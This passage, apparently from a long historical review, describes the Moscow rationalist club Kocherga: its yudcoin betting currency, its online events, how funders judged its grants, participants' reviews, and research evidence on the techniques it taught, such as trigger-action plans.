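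The organisers wanted people to bet partly because a wrong quiz answer has no consequences. Members had lost interest in the prediction markets, which needed a shared whiteboard that Matyukhin considered a bottleneck. With yudcoins, the group's own currency, two people who disagreed could bet without involving anyone else. If one of them is 80% sure of a claim and the other only 50%, the first can stake two yudcoins against the second's one. By their own estimates, the first expects to gain 0.4 of a yudcoin and the second 0.5. Over many such bets, an overconfident person should run out of yudcoins.

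Yudcoins were a familiar part of the meetups by October 2014, when the invitation *Moscow Meetup* (2014) promised them along with "positive reinforcement" and pizza. At first the organisers issued new ones at every meeting, so nobody could save them up. After Kocherga opened, they printed yudcoins as cards and gave some to club members on each visit. Members could use them for a small discount, so losing a bet could cost a little real money. Matyukhin did not say how often people bet, and by 2018 he mentioned yudcoins mainly as part of the discount scheme.

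Like the calibration exercise, Street Epistemology had people express their confidence as a number, but there was usually no answer sheet to check it against. After a conversation about whether God exists, for example, people couldn't find out whether "80%" had been too high.

### Online, 2020–2022

Kocherga moved its events to Zoom when the pandemic began. In June 2021, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, a review of earlier grant recipients, quoted Matyukhin as saying that Kocherga held 8–12 events a week, with about 100–120 registrations. That is 35–52 events a month, about as many as in the semi-basement in 2018. Attendance may have been lower, because the earlier figure of 100 a week was for people who attended, and some people who register for online events do not turn up.

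Matyukhin added that Kocherga had run some paid rationality trainings online, but he did not give their number, price or attendance. CFAR was not running regular workshops at the time. *How is it going with CFAR* reports that early in the pandemic CFAR's staff had considered online workshops and mentoring over Zoom but had not yet decided what to do.

The reading club also continued, now discussing individual essays by several writers. Its notes from this period, *Эссе с LessWrong* ("Essays from LessWrong"), are dated from August 2020 onwards. At one of the first sessions, the members read two essays on how people stop questioning their beliefs. In one, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that looking for irrationality in things like homeopathy keeps people from looking for it in themselves. In the other, Yudkowsky discusses the admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand. The members noted that rationality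 was a belief system too, and that unconditional praise of it discouraged criticism. The last dated entry is for a lecture on *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

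## How the programme was judged and whether it worked

English-speaking readers of LessWrong were enthusiastic when Matyukhin described Kocherga in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*. One called it among the most impressive things to come out of the rationalist movement and thought other local groups could learn from it. Several promised donations, and three named sums of $20, $30 and $50, totalling a tenth of the $1,000 a month he was hoping for.

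These readers were praising a venue and a community, and few of them could judge the teaching. The only reply about the curriculum came from the commenter who reported that people at CFAR wanted to discuss it, but who did not work there. Matyukhin felt that Kocherga was well known and respected in Moscow. He had no hard numbers, but he pointed to a crowdfunding campaign that had raised $7,000 the year before.

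### What the funders thought

Matyukhin applied unsuccessfully to two effective altruism funders, as he explained in the comments on *Kocherga's leaflet* (2019), his translation of a leaflet for Russian readers of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. He applied for a Community Building Grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism in December, outside its usual round, and its staff warned him that the bar would be higher. They refused and asked him to reapply. Only $150,000 was available in the next round, and he did not apply because Kocherga might have competed with a separate Russian effective altruism team. The EA Meta Fund told him that it was not interested for now and referred him back to the Community Building Grants. He did not report any criticism of the training from either funder.

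A commenter who sat on the committee of the Long-Term Future Fund then suggested that Matyukhin apply there. The fund, which supports projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, gave Kocherga $50,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists this among 21 grants worth $875,150, including $150,000 for CFAR. In his application, Matyukhin had promised to add two people to the team, carry out a new community-building strategy and improve the workshops "in terms of scale and content quality". He argued that the workshops attracted new members, kept up the community's standards of reasoning and made its members more productive.

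Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also worked on LessWrong, explained the decision. He was surprised by the size of the Russian rationalist community and took it as a sign that some of its organisers were competent. They had translated the Sequences and the Harry Potter novel, and had raised the money to distribute more than 7,000 printed copies of the latter. He also liked that Kocherga had preserved its culture while running a business and that it used CFAR's work.

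Habryka worried that Kocherga would pay less attention to its members' judgement as it identified more with effective altruism, as he thought some student groups had. He knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community, though he expected that the language barrier explained much of this. He wanted to talk to the organisers before making more grants of this kind. The grant reflects his trust in the organisers, but it isn't evidence that their training worked, because he cited no results from the workshops.

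Habryka also called Kocherga "financially self-sustaining", which was at best premature. In 2018 it was losing $1,000–3,000 a month. The losses were shrinking, and by that summer he regarded a loss of $1,500 as a bad month and $500 as acceptable. But in February 2019 he wrote that Kocherga was "still financially troubled", and the application Habryka quoted asked for help with expenses "until we become profitable on our own".

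Two years later Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 of the fund's grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He rated Kocherga's grant and four others "as successful as expected", and six higher. He had searched briefly on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, aiming for 80% of the value of an evaluation in 20% of the time. For Kocherga, he relied on Matyukhin's 2018 account, LessWrong profile and answers to Sempere's questions. According to Matyukhin, the grant kept Kocherga running until 2020, after which it operated online and covered its own costs.

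Sempere found the grant hard to evaluate because he was not Russian, and thought the case for Kocherga's impact had changed little in three years. His rating therefore shows little more than that Kocherga had stayed active. He gave no evidence on whether the workshops had improved.

### Participants and organisers

Only one participant seems to have published a review of a Kocherga workshop in Russian or English. It is a few lines in a long sceptical essay, *Extreme rationality still not that great*, published on LessWrong in June 2026. The reviewer had been one of the main organisers of LessWrong events in Saint Petersburg for two years. They left the workshop "obsessed with applied rationality", practised from CFAR's handbook and a series of online exercises called Hammertime, and worked with a friend to design a training programme, but the programme failed. Later, in psychotherapy, they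 decided that many of their goals had been very unhealthy.

The reviewer now considers almost all of CFAR's techniques useless. They make an exception for some ideas from Street Epistemology.

It is hard to say how much of this disappointment the workshop caused. It clearly inspired the reviewer to practise, as its teachers wanted, but the trouble came after much more practice, mostly guided by CFAR's texts. The reviewer also admits that blaming a group's ideology is more comforting than blaming one's own problems. Most people the reviewer knew in the Russian community had either come for the company and conversation or tried the techniques without benefit, and very few still used them. But an organiser's acquaintances are not a fair sample of Kocherga's graduates.

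According to the same essay, two other organisers were disappointed. Tanya Miropolskaya had a negative experience with applied rationality and the community. Matyukhin, who recorded a podcast in Russian with the reviewer, said the techniques had not helped him.

His remark is surprising because he had built the course himself. In 2018 he had written that Kocherga had changed many people's lives for the better, but his examples were of people who met their partners, changed careers, found jobs, read the Sequences and revised their beliefs. A good club can do most of that without teaching rationality techniques such as goal factoring, so both statements may be true.

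### Evidence from similar training

Nobody seems to have measured the results of Kocherga's own training. Matyukhin hoped to study its effect on people's lives as CFAR had done, but in 2018 this was still a plan.

CFAR had surveyed its participants before and after a workshop. It reported each change as an effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. For example, if average life satisfaction rose from 6.0 to 6.4 and the standard deviation was 2, the effect size would be 0.2. CFAR found no significant improvement in cognitive biases, but *Extreme rationality still not that great*, which reproduces the results, calls the study "terrible". The study was too small to detect three of the four biases it tested for, so it could not show that participants had lost them.

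Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret, because a before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without the workshop. People may sign up when their lives are going unusually badly, and many of them would have felt better some months later anyway. Those who enjoyed the workshop may also be more willing to answer the second survey. CFAR's workshops were longer than Kocherga's and had different teachers, so a good result there would not have shown that Kocherga's workshops worked.

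The evidence is much better for one of the techniques Kocherga taught, the trigger-action plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* cites a meta-analysis that combined the results of 94 studies covering more than 8,000 people. The average effect size was 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. Most of the people without a plan had also set a goal, so the benefit came from more than having a goal.

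Other estimates are smaller. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning and health behaviour in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 for self-reported behaviour, but only from 0.14 to 0.37 for objectively measured behaviour. People who have made a plan may exaggerate how well they kept to it. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, combined 42 studies of 12,957 children, whose average age was about ten and a half, and found an average effect of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.41). Kocherga's workshop was for adults, but 0.31 is within the range of the objective measurements, and about 0.3 is a more cautious guess for TAPs than 0.65.

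Field trials have had mixed results. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) reviews several studies of online learners. In one, writing a concrete study plan raised the proportion who completed a course by roughly 29%. In another, Baker, Evans and Dee randomised 18,043 learners and invited some to schedule their lecture time in advance, but the invitation did not make them more persistent. An invitation is a much weaker intervention than a class where people write and rehearse a plan. It is closer to the situation of Kocherga's graduates a few months after their training, when they knew how to make plans but nobody made sure they did.

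Experiments on implementation intentions usually test whether a plan helps with a particular goal. Kocherga was teaching people to make such plans for themselves, which could only help those who kept doing it. If a plan has an effect of 0.3 and a third of graduates are still making plans after six months, the average effect across all graduates is only 0.1.

These studies also are not evidence that the other classes work. CFAR, as quoted in the 2026 essay, says aversion factoring "is not derived from any particular body of psych research", although it draws lightly on exposure therapy.

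### How large a trial would have had to be

Kocherga could in principle have tested its workshop by dividing applicants at random, teaching half of them at once and the other half six months later, and comparing the two groups just before the second half began. Such a trial needs enough people to tell a real effect from chance. For an 80% probability of detecting an effect of size *d*, at the usual 5% level of significance, the number in each group is about:

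n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups.

| True effect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 38 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 356 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

A trial that included all of the roughly 150 people Kocherga had taught by August 2018 could have reliably detected an effect size of about 0.46 or more. Reliably detecting an effect size of 0.3 would have taken about seven years at Kocherga's rate of roughly 50 participants a year. A trial with only one year's participants would have missed an effect of that size more than 80% of the time, so failing to find one would have been very weak evidence that the training didn't work.

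Testing everyone at the start as well would have let the organisers account for differences between people that existed before the workshop. If the first and second scores had a correlation of 0.7, each group could have been about half the size. But the trial would still have needed about 180 people, more than Kocherga had taught in its first three years. If Kocherga had grown as Matyukhin hoped, he could have recruited enough people for the full trial in about a year.

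### The sceptics and their critics

The argument that rationality training brings little practical gain is older than CFAR. The 2026 essay takes its title from one that Scott Alexander published on LessWrong in 2009. Alexander thought studying rationality had made his thinking clearer, but he saw little evidence that it made people more successful. He suspected people were usually held back by not doing what they already knew they should.

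Alexander wrote three years before CFAR existed, about people who had read and discussed rationality online. Much of what CFAR and Kocherga later taught, including TAPs and aversion factoring, was meant to address the problem he had named. The 2026 essay cites him to support its verdict on CFAR's techniques, but he could not have been judging them.

*Extreme rationality still not that great* argues, among other things, that the psychology behind the training is less settled than rationalists tend to assume. One example is the extra weight that prospect theory gives to losses, commonly set at 2.25. The essay cites one meta-analysis that puts the figure at 1.955 and another that puts it at 1.31. With 1.955, a coin toss to win $150 or lose $100 has a value of about −15, so the theory still predicts that a person will refuse it. With 1.31, the value is about +3, so the theory predicts that the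 person will accept and can't explain why so many people refuse.

The essay also gives a reason to doubt the lesson of Tower of Chaos, that players should try arrangements their own guess forbids. It cites work by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who showed that the best test depends on the kind of rule. Suppose there are 1,000 possible arrangements. The true rule allows 20 of them, a player's guess allows 30, and 10 fit both. Trying an arrangement the guess allows has a 20 in 30 chance of exposing the mistake, compared with 10 in 970, or about 1%, for one it forbids.

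Many real problems have a narrow right answer, such as one disease among thousands, rather than a broad one like "more feet than hands on the mat". For such problems, the ordinary habit of testing what one expects to work may be a good one, and players who had practised only on broad rules could have learned to waste their time.

The essay objects that people already do something like goal factoring without noticing. It supposes that the teacher in CFAR's example would probably have thought of letting his students do the marking anyway. The technique is useful only if people look for alternatives too rarely and can tell which decisions deserve the effort, because applying it to everything would be exhausting and applying it occasionally might miss the cases that matter. The doubt is reasonable, but nobody knows what the teacher would have done without the technique, and the essay doesn't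 compare people who use goal factoring with people who don't.

The essay cites the end of CFAR's workshops as evidence that they had failed, but CFAR had already resumed them. CFAR's ambitions do seem to have shrunk, since Kingsley and pregreene want the March 2027 workshop to feel like "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists".

Anna Salamon conceded in *Comment reply* that CFAR made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helped people with difficult problems such as AI risk. Her main guess was that it met much the same barriers as other self-help movements. A reader who responded to *Comment reply* suggested that teachers of rationality need fast, good feedback from reality, and that work on AI risk provides even less of it than teaching does. Some of Kocherga's classes also lacked such feedback. After an internal double crux, for example, nobody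 could check whether the participant had settled on the right wish.

A LessWrong reader who had only skimmed the 2026 essay replied that rationality was mostly useful for ambitious and confusing projects, for coping with upheavals such as the pandemic, and for being a good citizen, but not especially good for becoming happy and well adjusted. If so, a survey of life satisfaction could miss most of the benefit. But Kocherga's workshop spent much of its two days on personal plans, habits and aversions, and if those classes worked, the results should have been visible in people's ordinary lives.
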